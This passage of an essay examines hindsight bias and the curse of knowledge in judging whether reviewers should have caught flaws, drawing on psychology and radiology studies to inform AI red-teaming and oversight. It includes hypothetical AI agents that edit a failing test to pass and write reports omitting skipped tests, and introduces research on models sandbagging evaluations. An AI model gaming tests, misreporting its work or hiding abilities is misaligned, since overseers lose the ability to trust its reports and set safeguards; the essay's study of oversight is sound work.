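The method is also less practical because it requires recording blind viewers first. Anyone who has recorded blind reviewers looking at a flawed output can just count how many of them caught the flaw. The method makes more sense when there are only a few recordings and the evaluator has to predict what a larger group would do. In the experiment, the dots came from the 31 performers whose eyes the researchers had tracked, and the evaluators were predicting the answers of the 97 people in the first experiment. The method could also help after an incident, when only one reviewer saw the output and the issue is whether she should have caught the fault. A record of what she opened and how long she spent on it might replace the dots.

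Nobody seems to have tried this with AI outputs. Earlier studies found that novices benefit from seeing where an expert looks when examining chest X-rays, aircraft fuselages or computer programs. So gaze can carry useful information about code, but those studies showed the expert's gaze to novices, and the red-teamer needs to see where novices look.

### How large the bias is in general

In a 1975 experiment, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. Wu and colleagues plotted informed against uninformed estimates for both that experiment and their own blurred photographs, and the two curves matched closely (R² = 0.87). Two tasks can produce similar curves for different reasons, but the match makes it less likely that the bias in judging the photographs is specific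 to vision.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean of d = 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't. Almanac questions, such as the length of a river, produced larger effects than real events or case histories.

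Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reached a similar result in *The hindsight bias*, an earlier synthesis of 122 studies. They found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. This corresponds to a d of about 0.35 for groups of equal size. The average d for the blurred photographs was somewhat higher, at 0.52.

More recent work consists of reviews and individual replications. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment. One, with 890 people, succeeded (d = 0.60), and two lower-profile attempts from 2024 and 2025 failed. Another entry in the record, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists a successful repeat of a related 1977 experiment with 608 people (d = 0.40). Two failures are weak evidence against so many studies, but they suggest that the bias won't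 appear in every study that tests for it.

The bias can even reverse. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which people read about an invented battle, learned who had won, and judged how likely that result would seem to a reader who didn't know it. If they also learned that the winners had better discipline, they overestimated that likelihood. If they learned an irrelevant fact, such as which side had marched first, they showed no bias. If they learned that the losers had better discipline, they thought the uninformed reader would expect the wrong side to win. By analogy, an evaluator might not overrate the detectability of a flaw in a program that passes all its tests and comes with a sensible explanation, because both suggest that the program is correct. This would depend on her noticing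 those reassuring signs, which she may not do if she looks straight at the flaw.

We can't work out from these averages how many percentage points to subtract from an informed estimate. A d of 0.39 could mean 4 points or 15, depending on how widely people's answers vary. Most of the studies also concern the likelihood of events or the answers to questions, not other people's chances of noticing something.

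### Remedies that leave the evaluator informed

Warning people about the bias is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work. Warnings failed when Fischhoff tried them in the 1970s and when Harley and colleagues tried them with blurred faces. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that they have no discernible effect. Repeated testing with feedback also failed to reduce the bias in a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell. So a red-teamer who knows about the curse of knowledge should expect to be about as biased as one who has never heard of it.

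Asking people to think of alternatives has a better record, but reviewers disagree about how much better. In one study, physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. Roese and Vohs call the strategy consistently effective. Across five studies with 18 questions in total, Wu and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the bias on 10 questions and significantly increased it on 2. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies, although attempts to increase it succeeded.

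Ten reductions in 18 are far more than chance would produce, so the strategy probably has some effect, but "consistently" is too strong. The meta-analysis may also hide that effect, because its average includes methods that fail. A plausible explanation for the two increases is that people who struggle to think of alternatives take the struggle as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives. The red-teamer could name two other places where a reviewer might expect to find a bug, or two reasons to approve the code. It is unknown whether this would improve her predictions of what others notice, since the successful studies mostly dealt with diagnoses, legal cases and historical events.

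Discrediting the information works best. When researchers tell people that the answer they just learned was false, the bias shrinks a good deal or disappears. This suggests that people can set an answer aside when they stop believing it, but the method is of little use to an evaluator. A red-teamer who planted a bug can't be persuaded that it isn't there, and in most other cases the flaw is real, so someone would have to lie to the evaluator about it.

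Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, offer slightly more hope. They had people estimate the probability of an outcome they already knew, then estimate it again as if they didn't know it. The second estimates were lower. People can evidently adjust when a question clearly asks for a different point of view, which is more specific than a warning to avoid a bias. But a lower estimate isn't necessarily accurate, as the control group in the photograph experiment showed, and people may adjust partly to give the answer they think the questioner wants.

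Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias either. According to Roese and Vohs, the 1991 synthesis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 one, which defined experts more strictly, found no relation. Experts may be less biased when they recall their own earlier judgments, because they remember them better. The red-teamer has known about the bug from the start, so she has no earlier judgment to recall.

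In a small 1987 experiment by Davies, people showed less hindsight bias when they could consult notes of what they had thought before they learned the outcome. A colleague who hasn't seen the bug can still make such notes, by reviewing the code and writing down what she suspects and what she would approve before she finds out where the flaw is. Neither she nor the red-teamer could reconstruct that view of the code afterwards, though her notes would record only one reviewer's view.

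## Liars and readers who overrate how visible a deception is

Nobody made the blurred photographs to mislead, but red teams also have to judge texts that someone wrote to deceive. Suppose the red-teamer writes a progress report like one an AI agent might produce. It correctly says that every test the agent ran has passed, but leaves out two tests that the agent skipped because it expected them to fail. She predicts how many reviewers will become suspicious. Then she tells a colleague about the skipped tests, shows him the report and asks for his prediction.

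Both of them know all about the deception, but she wrote it and he only heard about it. She is in the position of a liar guessing how many people will see through her, while he is more like a reader who knows what a message means and has to guess how somebody else will take it. Psychologists have studied the two positions separately. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, define the illusion of transparency as overestimating how far others notice one's own inner states, and the illusory transparency of intention as overestimating how clear the meaning of an ambiguous remark is to others when it is clear to oneself. They suggest that both errors come from the belief that one's own experience is a reasonable guide to other people's.

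### What liars expect

Liars tend to think they are easier to catch than they are. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec found this in three studies in *The illusion of transparency* (1998), and in two more they found that people overestimated how much their disgust showed. The researchers attribute the error to anchoring. When a liar imagines how she looks to others, she starts from her own vivid awareness of the lie. She then adjusts for the fact that others can't feel what she feels, but not by enough. In a later experiment, people who read true and false memories aloud to an audience also overestimated how many listeners would correctly identify the liar.

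The illusion may involve more than the curse of knowledge. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who tried to hide their preferences thought they had revealed more than they had. A further study ruled out the curse of knowledge as the whole explanation. If it were, anyone who knew a negotiator's preferences would overestimate how obvious they were just as much as the negotiator did.

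In an experiment by Boaz Keysar, described in the University of Chicago Chronicle, speakers also overestimated how well they conveyed their meaning. They tried to convey one meaning of a sentence that had two, such as one in which either Angela or a man could have been holding the gun. Although they knew the sentences were ambiguous, they wrongly believed they had been understood in 46 percent of the cases where they could make that mistake, and made the opposite mistake in only 12 percent. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this research, adds that people who overheard the speakers and knew what they meant did not overestimate in this way, and expected listeners to understand 56 percent of the time.

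The red-teamer may therefore be a worse judge of her report than her colleague. She remembers choosing each phrase to hide something, so those phrases may look more suspicious to her than to anyone else. But readers of a written report can't see its author's face or hear her voice, so liars might overestimate how visible their deception is less in writing than in person. The error can still occur in writing, at least when the writer wants to be understood. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites research in which people overestimated how well they conveyed sarcasm by email.

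In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, however, people did not overestimate how often others would catch their lies. Senders predicted how often receivers would believe their true and false videos. The table restates the results as the share of videos that receivers disbelieved:

| | Senders' prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| False videos disbelieved | 49% | 48% |
| True videos disbelieved | 33% | 44% |

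The senders predicted the average detection rate almost exactly but underestimated the false alarm rate by 11 points. Their predictions for individual false videos, however, had no correlation with how persuasive those videos were. A red-teamer with the same weakness could know what share of deceptive reports reviewers would catch but not which ones. The ratings of planted flaws in AI research transcripts were better, with a correlation of 0.53.

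The number of options receivers had may explain why these senders did not overestimate. Receivers who can only believe or disbelieve a video, and who do little better than chance, will disbelieve about half the videos, so a sender who guesses near the middle of the scale will be about right. But if listeners have to pick one liar out of five speakers, they will be right 20 percent of the time by chance, and the same guess is far too high. The tendency to guess near the middle, which also complicated the card trick, could therefore make liars look badly biased in one task and well calibrated in another.

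### Readers who know that a remark is sarcastic

The colleague is in a position much like that of the readers in Keysar's 1994 experiments. *Language users as problem solvers* (Keysar, 1998) describes one of the stories. Mark takes his parents to a restaurant that his office mate June has called marvelous. In one version the food is unimpressive and the service mediocre, and in the other he enjoys the dinner. Either way, he tells June the next morning that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". June doesn't know how the dinner went, and readers judge whether she will think he is being sarcastic.

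According to *Illusion of Transparency*, 59 percent of readers who knew that the dinner was bad expected June to perceive sarcasm, compared with 3 percent of those who knew it was good, even though June has the same information in both versions. The effect was just as large when Mark left a note instead of speaking, so readers weren't just imagining a sarcastic tone of voice. The effect grew when readers had to answer quickly. Keysar takes this as a sign that people begin with their own interpretation and need time to correct for what the other person doesn't know.

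A meaning can seem obvious even when it is wrong. Keysar and Bly taught people the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high". Some learned its original meaning, that the future looks promising, and others learned that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group thought that someone who had never heard the idiom would be more likely to choose the meaning that group had learned. In the same way, a colleague who is mistakenly told that an honest report is deceptive might think the deception is obvious.

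No real June read the note, so the experiments did not measure a blind detection rate. They show that knowledge changed readers' answers, but not which readers were closer to the truth. To find out, Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan repeated Keysar's result in *Illusory transparency revisited* (2000) and then added stories that left out the private information, such as how the dinner went. Readers of these stories judged remarks to be sarcastic just as often as readers who knew that the event had gone badly. Gerrig and colleagues conclude that private knowledge does not mislead people.

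That conclusion seems too strong. If uninformed readers answer like those who know the dinner was bad, then readers who know it was good expect June to perceive less sarcasm than uninformed readers do. Knowing that Mark is sincere seems to make them underrate the chance that June will doubt him. The senders made a similar mistake about their true videos. So an evaluator who knows which outputs are clean may underestimate false alarms even when her estimate of the detection rate is accurate.

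Keysar (2000) answered his critics in *The Illusory Transparency of Intention*, but the argument continued. In *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?*, the critics attributed the effect to demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that hint at the answer the researchers want. *Who Knows What?* (Klin and Weingartner, 2009) reports three more experiments with written messages, and the effect appeared again, even when the reader was not the intended recipient. Overseers are often in that position, since they read what an AI system has written for a user. *Lifting the curse of knowing* reports that training with feedback improves perspective-taking, although feedback made no apparent difference in the 1989 experiment on company earnings.

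Unlike a liar, a sarcastic speaker usually wants people to catch on. Keysar tested a version of the story in which Mark dislikes the dinner but praises it to spare June's feelings. On average, readers rated the sarcasm June would perceive at about 6.5 when Mark was being sarcastic, 4.6 when he had enjoyed the dinner and 4.4 when he was telling the white lie. In the white-lie version, readers knew he had disliked the dinner but did not expect June to be able to tell from his words. Gerrig and colleagues likewise found that readers used private knowledge appropriately when a story gave the characters a reason to hide what they meant.

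The red-teamer's colleague is more like the white-lie readers, because the progress report's author also wants to hide something. So we can't assume that he will overrate how visible the deception is just because readers overrate how visible sarcasm is. The white-lie result doesn't show that he won't, either, because readers judged whether June would perceive sarcasm, and she could suspect a polite lie without perceiving any. Also, once the colleague knows about the skipped tests, the words "every test the agent ran" may stand out to him, as the missing shadow stood out to the students who knew about it.

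### Where Vicki looks for her violin

In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom gave adults a version of a task that psychologists use with young children. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the four containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants give the probability that Vicki will look first in each container when she returns.

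Birch and Bloom asked participants how likely Vicki was to look first in each of several containers for a violin that Denise had moved while Vicki was away. Some participants learned that the violin was now in the red container, and others learned only that Denise had moved it to "another container". Vicki didn't see the move, so this information has no bearing on where she would look. But participants who knew the violin was in the red container gave a 34 percent chance that she would look there first, compared with 23 percent among those who didn't know where it was. A third group learned that it was in a purple container, which stood somewhere Vicki had less reason to look, and they showed no significant bias towards purple. Birch and Bloom concluded that people project their knowledge when it fits a plausible story about what the other person will do.

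There were only about 50 people in each group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven more times with 3,074 people in total. The table compares people who knew that the violin was in the red container with people who didn't know where it was:

| Experiment | People in the two groups | Increase in the rating for red |
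|---|---|---|
| Birch and Bloom | 107 | 11 points |
| Replication 1 | 262 | −0.4 points |
| Replication 2 | 259 | 11.2 points |
| Replication 3 | 212 | 3.7 points |
| Replication 4 | 203 | 1.9 points |
| Replication 5 | 205 | 6.0 points |
| Replication 6 | 154 | 2.7 points |
| Replication 7 | 609 | 5.6 points |

The replications found an average effect of between 4 and 5 points. The standardized effect was d = 0.20, less than half the original 0.469 and about half the average for hindsight bias in general. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a new study would need 394 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

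Even the one replication that matched the original result casts doubt on the explanation. In that experiment, people who knew the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher, at 31 percent. So did people who read a version in which Denise rearranged the containers and the story never mentioned the violin again, at 29 percent. Neither group had any reason to think the violin was in the red container, so something else must have raised their ratings. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt conclude that the effect may be too small to matter much when people judge each other's perspectives in real life.

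That may be true of tasks like this one but not of AI oversight. Participants can work out what Vicki believes from the simple fact that she last saw the violin in the blue container. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning* (2021) draws a related distinction between hindsight bias, which involves uncertain judgments, and false-belief tasks, which involve beliefs that people hold with certainty. The red-teamer knows exactly which report the reviewers will see, but she has to guess what they will notice in it and how they will interpret it. That leaves more room for her own knowledge to influence her guess.

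### Outcomes that seem less foreseeable afterwards

The bias can also reverse, as it did for some readers of the invented battle. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, had 46 younger and 45 older adults listen to 16 stories about everyday events such as a dentist appointment and imagine themselves in each. Before hearing how a story ended, participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable the ending was, and how well they expected things to turn out. They then heard the stories again with a good or bad ending, repeated the first two ratings and tried to recall their original expectation. All scales ran from 0 to 100.

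They misremembered their expectations as 7.2 points closer to the actual ending than they had been, which is ordinary hindsight bias. But in the same session, they also rated the endings 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before. Older adults' memories shifted more than younger adults' did, while foreseeability and inevitability ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups.

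Foreseeability fell further after bad endings, perhaps because people were protecting themselves from blame. Groß and Bayen doubt this is the main reason, because the feelings people reported had little connection with the size of the bias. Participants had mostly expected good endings, so the bad ones may have surprised them. The stories also gave no explanation of why things turned out as they did, and people find an outcome more inevitable when they can explain it.

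These participants judged their own foresight about imagined events, so the result doesn't directly apply to predictions about reviewers. But surprise could bias an evaluator in the opposite direction, as it did with trivia questions. An investigator who finds that an AI agent lied for no apparent reason may conclude that nobody could have caught the lie.

Responsibility could have a similar effect. Groß and Bayen cite a study by Mark and Mellor in which laid-off factory workers showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than workers who kept their jobs. A manager whose team approved a deceptive report might likewise take comfort in thinking the deception was invisible.

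### Correcting an estimate for a deceptive text

Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate works badly when some flaws are harder to detect than others, and is even riskier when the tasks differ. In the picture experiment, the informed students' estimates were 38 points too high. If the video senders had subtracted 38 points from their prediction that receivers would disbelieve 49 percent of lies, they would have predicted 11 percent. The true figure was 48 percent, so their error would have grown from 1 point to 37. Subtracting 4 or 5 points, the correction taken from the violin experiments, would have removed little of the students' error. Neither correction would have helped the senders estimate false alarms, which they underestimated.

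Deceptive texts probably vary as much as these tasks do. Suppose a summary contradicts a table on the same page. The colleague who knows about the contradiction can see it, and the picture experiment suggests that he will expect too many others to see it as well. Now suppose a report states that all the tests passed, and reviewers have no access to the test records. Even if he knows the statement is false, he can't point to anything on the page that shows it. As with Vicki, he can work out what the reviewers believe from what they have seen, and his estimate may need little correction. The report about the skipped tests falls between these cases, because its wording contains only a faint clue.

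A red team that subtracts too much from its estimate of how easy its deceptive reports are to catch will give the blue team too much credit for catching them.

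## Missed cancers read again with and without the diagnosis

Radiologists often face the same kind of judgment as the red-teamer with her planted flaws. When a patient turns out to have cancer, a reviewer may re-examine an earlier scan that a colleague passed as normal and ask whether the colleague should have seen the cancer. The reviewer has years of training and the original image, but also knows the diagnosis. Because hospitals keep old scans, researchers can show the same image to readers who don't know the diagnosis and compare their answers with the reviewer's.

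### The same mammograms read twice

Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients With Impalpable Breast Carcinoma*, studied 152 earlier mammograms from 73 patients whose cancers were too small to feel and were later found on a mammogram. Reviewers who did not know about the later cancers reported evidence of cancer in 30 patients (41 percent). Reviewers who could compare the earlier mammograms with the later ones saw evidence in another 25, for a total of 55 (75 percent). The abstract mentions no normal scans in the set. If there were none, the 41 percent may be too high, because readers who see one suspicious scan after another come to expect them.

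In the projection model, the 34-point gap is s − b, which is multiplied by r to give the overestimate. The overestimate itself wasn't measured, because nobody asked the informed reviewers to predict how many others would see the cancer. With the illustrative r of 0.3, an informed reviewer would overestimate the blind detection rate by about 10 points, and with the 0.48 from the picture experiment, by about 16. In a quarter of these patients, even the informed reviewers found no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram, whereas the earlier examples mostly assumed that anyone who knows a flaw can point to it.

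The 41 percent also doesn't measure what share of all breast cancers a radiologist would catch. None of these earlier scans had led to a diagnosis, so the group excluded most of the cancers that were easy to see.

### How much the reviewers knew

Three other studies examined how many cancers the original readers had missed, which bears more directly on blame. All three looked at interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds in women whose last screening mammogram was judged normal.

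In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (Hofvind et al., 2005), six radiologists with 9 to 34 years of experience reviewed 231 interval cancers from Norway's national screening programme. The full set also included 117 cancers that screening had found and 373 normal cases, and the blind reviews mixed the three kinds of case. The radiologists read the scans blind, both alone and in pairs, and with the diagnosis, both alone and as a group that had to agree.

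*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) describes an experiment by Moberg and colleagues in which reviewers never saw the later films. In one review, 59 interval cancers were mixed with 416 other films, nearly all free of cancer. In the other, the reviewers saw only interval cancers.

Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, hid the review most thoroughly. They changed the labels on 21 old cases and added them to the daily work of three experienced radiologists, never more than one a day. They compared the results with those of the centre's standard review, in which radiologists read 17 to 20 interval cancers mixed with 80 normal mammograms but are told that it is a review.

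| Study | What the reviewers knew | Cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 231 cancers | Nothing about the individual case | 20% alone, 23% in pairs |
| | The diagnosis | 36% alone, 34% as a group |
| Stockholm, 59 cancers | That some of the films came before a cancer | 12–15% |
| | That every film came before a cancer | 25–27% |
| Daily-work pilot, 21 cancers | Nothing, not even that it was a review | 14% |
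| | That it was a review containing some cancers | 29% |

In each study, the reviewers who knew more judged nearly twice as many cancers to have been missed. The difference in the pilot is only three cancers, too few to prove much alone. But its better-informed reviewers knew about as much as the blind reviewers in the other two studies, which suggests that the blind reviewers' figures in those studies may also be too high. Some of the drop in daily work may also come from the rarity of cancer there, because people find a smaller share of faults when faults are rare.

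In Norway, discussion did little to correct for knowing the diagnosis. The group that knew it classed 78 cancers as missed, compared with 83 for individuals who knew it. When investigators all know how an incident ended, their agreement is poor evidence that an overseer should have caught the problem.

The definition of a miss made an even larger difference. Reviewers scored each case on a five-point scale of suspicion. Hofvind and colleagues counted 39 missed cancers when a miss required at least four radiologists to give a score of 2 ("probably benign") or more, but three when it required a score of 4 ("probably malignant") or more. So the share of the same 231 cancers counted as missed can range from 1 to 36 percent. An informed review can even produce a lower figure than a blind one if the blind readers flag scans too freely.

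Counting false alarms guards against this. In Stockholm's mixed review, the three reviewers had almost the same figures for missed cancers but flagged 3, 8 and 11 percent of the normal cases. A review that contains only cancers can't reveal differences in false alarms, but it can reveal lucky guesses if reviewers have to mark the place. When Stockholm's reviewers saw only cancers, one screening unit marked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the correct area. The published rates count only correct marks, and including the wrong ones would have nearly doubled that unit's rate.

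### What jurors see once someone points

These differences matter in malpractice trials, where the reviewer is an expert witness and the jury sees the scan only after learning what happened to the patient. Unlike the radiologist, the jurors are also told where to look. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it can become "so obvious that lay persons sitting as jurors can see it". It is then hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist who was trained and paid to see it, especially if the patient died because of the delay.

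In *Where's Waldo?*, published in Applied Radiology, an expert witness for the defence describes how he tried to give jurors a sense of the original task. He gave them about a minute to find the cartoon character Waldo in a crowded picture and reminded them that they at least knew he was there. Then he showed them a picture in which Waldo stood almost alone, and compared it to the poster-sized scans they had been looking at all week. Some jurors smiled and nodded. The exercise gave them a little experience of searching, which the students who were told the answer in the picture experiment never had, but we don't know whether it changed anyone's estimate of how hard the scan was to read.

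The law doesn't necessarily require radiologists to see everything that others can see later. Brady also quotes a passage, cited by Berlin, in which a Wisconsin appeals court held that the issue is whether a physician used reasonable skill and care. A careful radiologist can still miss something that an average one would have found. But general evidence about missed cancers may not help a defendant much. Morton reports in *Do courts recognize the limitations of chest x-ray for lung cancer?* that Kulkarni and colleagues reviewed court cases and concluded that the known limits of chest X-rays do not count in the radiologist's defence, because those limits are figures about populations.

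Blind readings of the disputed scan itself would answer that complaint. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, tried this with a CT scan from a settled lawsuit. Four experts for the plaintiff had identified two fractured vertebrae and a one-millimetre widening of the joints beside one of them. The radiologist who first read the scan had described none of these, and the case rested on the widening. The researchers mixed the scan with five others, to resemble a normal emergency caseload, and sent all six to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit. Nineteen (61 percent) reported one of the fractures, but nobody reported the other fracture or the widening.

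None of the 31 readers detected the widening, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10 percent, so a few radiologists might have seen it. That is still far below the rate one would expect for a sign that any competent reader should notice. Yee's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony* reports that the researchers had told the readers the study would evaluate their performance, so they had some reason to be careful. But the result doesn't entirely favour the defence, since most of the readers found a fracture that the original radiologist had not reported.

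Knowledge of the outcome may not be the only reason the experts disagreed with the panel. In Yee's article, Semelka attributes the disagreement to the experts being paid by one side. Lawyers could also consult several experts and call only those who see the abnormality. Berlin, who was not involved in the study, told Yee that replacing expert witnesses with a blind panel was "impractical and naive", because a jury hears one expert from each side. His objection is to using the method in court, and an AI developer that controls its own investigations could adopt it more easily.

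### When the informed reader is right

The panel can't settle whether the joints really were wider. The four experts may have seen a real difference that 31 other people overlooked. The same may apply to the 25 patients whose cancers only Harvey's informed reviewers could see, because someone who knows the answer can find real evidence that others miss. The later mammogram showed where each tumour was, and a slight irregularity in the same place on the earlier one may well have been its beginning.

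In *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023), 34 radiologists judged whether abnormal mammograms with varying amounts of visual noise contained a mass or a calcification. For the noisiest images, their accuracy was 0.60 when they had already seen clearer versions and 0.55 when they had not, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). Prior knowledge apparently helped the radiologists see more of what was in the image, as well as affecting what they believed about it.

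Knowledge can also make people see signs that are not there. In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms, 2016), 12 radiologists looked for tumours in 40 chest X-rays, 20 of them normal. The first time, they read only that each patient had had a cough for more than three weeks. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, without knowing they were the same. This time they read that a lung tumour had been found in every patient six months after the X-ray, and which lobe it was in.

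With this information, they correctly located 45 percent of the tumours, up from 35 percent. The clearest improvement was for the five faintest tumours, of which they found about two on average, up from about one. But on the normal images, their false alarms in the lobe they had been told about rose from an average of 4.2 per radiologist to 7.8. Across all the images, wrong marks elsewhere in the lungs fell from 219 to 68. The radiologists had evidently shifted their attention to the suspect lobe.

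All the radiologists did the two readings in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though it would not obviously produce more false alarms in one particular place. The share of abnormal images that they flagged for any reason did not change significantly, so Littlefair and colleagues would have missed most of the effect if they had not recorded where the radiologists pointed.

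A warning appeared to help in a different experiment. In *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception* (Chen, Littlefair and colleagues, 2020), 16 radiologists sharpened blurred chest X-rays until they could see a nodule, then blurred them again until it disappeared. The two points differed significantly, and knowing where the nodule was had a larger effect for fainter nodules. After the researchers explained hindsight bias and asked the radiologists to counteract it, the difference was no longer significant. This result conflicts with earlier experiments, in which warnings failed. But the radiologists had already done the task once, and no group repeated it without a warning, so practice could explain the change. They were also adjusting their own responses to an image, which may be easier than predicting what other people will notice.

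### Present in the image or found in ordinary work

Even if an informed reader is right about the sign, she has answered only one of two questions:

- Was the evidence in the image?
- Would a competent reader have found it in ordinary work?

Reviewers often decide at the same time whether a cancer was visible and whether it looked suspicious enough to call the patient back. In *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening*, for example, radiologists with access to all the images and reports sorted cancers into those that were not visible, those that showed only a minimal sign, and those that the original readers had missed or misinterpreted. Putting a cancer in the last group required both decisions. The radiologists could see for themselves whether the cancer was visible, but they already knew the diagnosis when they judged whether the original readers should have called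 the patient back.

Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, make a similar distinction between when a disease is present and when a doctor could diagnose it. In their example, a patient with a cough and a slight fever is diagnosed with flu, and two days later another doctor finds pneumonia on an X-ray. We can't determine from that X-ray whether the first doctor overlooked a sign or there was nothing to find yet.

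If an earlier scan contains a sign of cancer, a hospital can use it to train radiologists or software. If it contains none, more careful reading would not have helped, and the patient needed a different test or an earlier appointment. In *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports*, Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2022) show an easy way for a hospital to collect abnormalities that were missed but visible in retrospect. They searched 135,251 reports from a Japanese hospital for wording such as "looking back" and "re-reading", and found 962 abnormalities that earlier reports had not mentioned, or 0.71 per 100 examinations and 1.4 per working day. The most common type, at 22 percent, was a localized lesion in the lung on a CT scan, so extra checks might help most there.

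The true number is probably higher, because some abnormalities visible in retrospect never get into a report and doctors are often reluctant to record their colleagues' mistakes. The hospital's figure also doesn't measure how many of the 962 findings a competent colleague would have seen at the time. Berlin recommends writing that "in retrospect" a lesion was present on the earlier image, and avoiding words like "missed" or "error", advice that Noguchi and colleagues repeat. This wording leaves open whether the lesion should have been seen at the time.

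How far to rely on readers, and whether to blame one for missing a cancer, depends partly on whether a competent reader would have found the evidence. *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) compared an informed panel's verdicts with the scores two radiologists had independently given each mammogram at the original screening. The study covered 1,223 cancers found at a later screening and 1,007 interval cancers.

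| | Later screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Panel said missed: at least one original reader had been suspicious | 31% | 21% |
| Panel said not missed: at least one original reader had been suspicious | 10% | 8% |

The panel's verdicts clearly carry some information, because the original readers were about three times as likely to have been suspicious of the cancers it classed as missed. But neither original reader had marked anything suspicious in 69 percent of those cancers in one group and 79 percent in the other. These figures understate how well readers do in general, since the study excluded cancers they caught the first time. Still, the figures suggest that an informed panel is better at ranking cases by difficulty than at judging which ones should have been caught.

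The two kinds of review can also be used in sequence. According to AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings*, an expert compared earlier and later mammograms for 493 cancers and judged that 286 (58 percent) were visible in retrospect. Five blinded radiologists then judged the earlier films. This sequence can show how often blinded readers find the cancers that an informed expert considers visible. Hofvind and colleagues also recommend using both designs to learn from missed cancers.

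### A flaw in an AI agent's transcript

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair its refund software. The program fails one of its tests, so at step 140 of 300 the agent changes the expected refund in that test from $12 to $15 and writes "updating an outdated test". A human reviewer approves the work, and the company overpays refunds for a month. An investigator then searches the transcript for the test, finds the line in a minute, and concludes the reviewer should have caught it.

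Anyone can confirm that the line is in the transcript, whereas readers of a mammogram may disagree about whether a shadow exists. But the line may not have been a sign of trouble. Agents also update tests that really are outdated, and a reader who doesn't know about the refunds may find nothing wrong with the remark. Most of the abnormalities that only Harvey's informed reviewers saw were similarly ambiguous. They were asymmetric densities, areas where one breast looks denser than the other, and according to the study, failing to act on them is not necessarily an error.

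To find out how strong the line was as evidence, the investigator can look for similar edits in transcripts that ended well. If 30 in 100 harmless transcripts contain one, a monitor that stops every such edit would have prevented the overpayments but would also interrupt 30 in 100 good runs. That may be acceptable for refund software but too disruptive elsewhere. If the agent had changed the test through a tool that leaves no record, reviewers would have had nothing to find. In that case, the company should improve its logs before hiring more reviewers.

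None of this shows whether the reviewer should have noticed. To find that out, the company has to mix the whole transcript in with ordinary ones and give them to other reviewers, who get the usual amount of time. If 5 out of 20 object to the edit, the reviewer did no worse than most of her colleagues would have, and the company can't count on human review to stop this kind of flaw. If 16 out of 20 object, it makes sense to ask whether she was tired, rushed or badly trained. But four of the 20 still missed it, so the miss alone doesn't prove that she was careless.

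If the company averages such results over all its incidents, it will underestimate how detectable flaws are in general, unless it also includes the flaws its reviewers caught. Every transcript in the collection got past a reviewer, just as every earlier mammogram in Harvey's study had failed to produce a diagnosis.

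## A blinded team searching for AI models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging is when an AI model hides its abilities during a test. Each wrong answer may pass for an honest mistake, so an investigator looking back may find nothing as definite as the one bad line in the refund agent's transcript. Developers decide how many safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous skills such as hacking, so a model that hid those skills could be released with too few safeguards.

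In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could catch a model hiding its abilities without being told which models were doing so. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic.

### How the game worked

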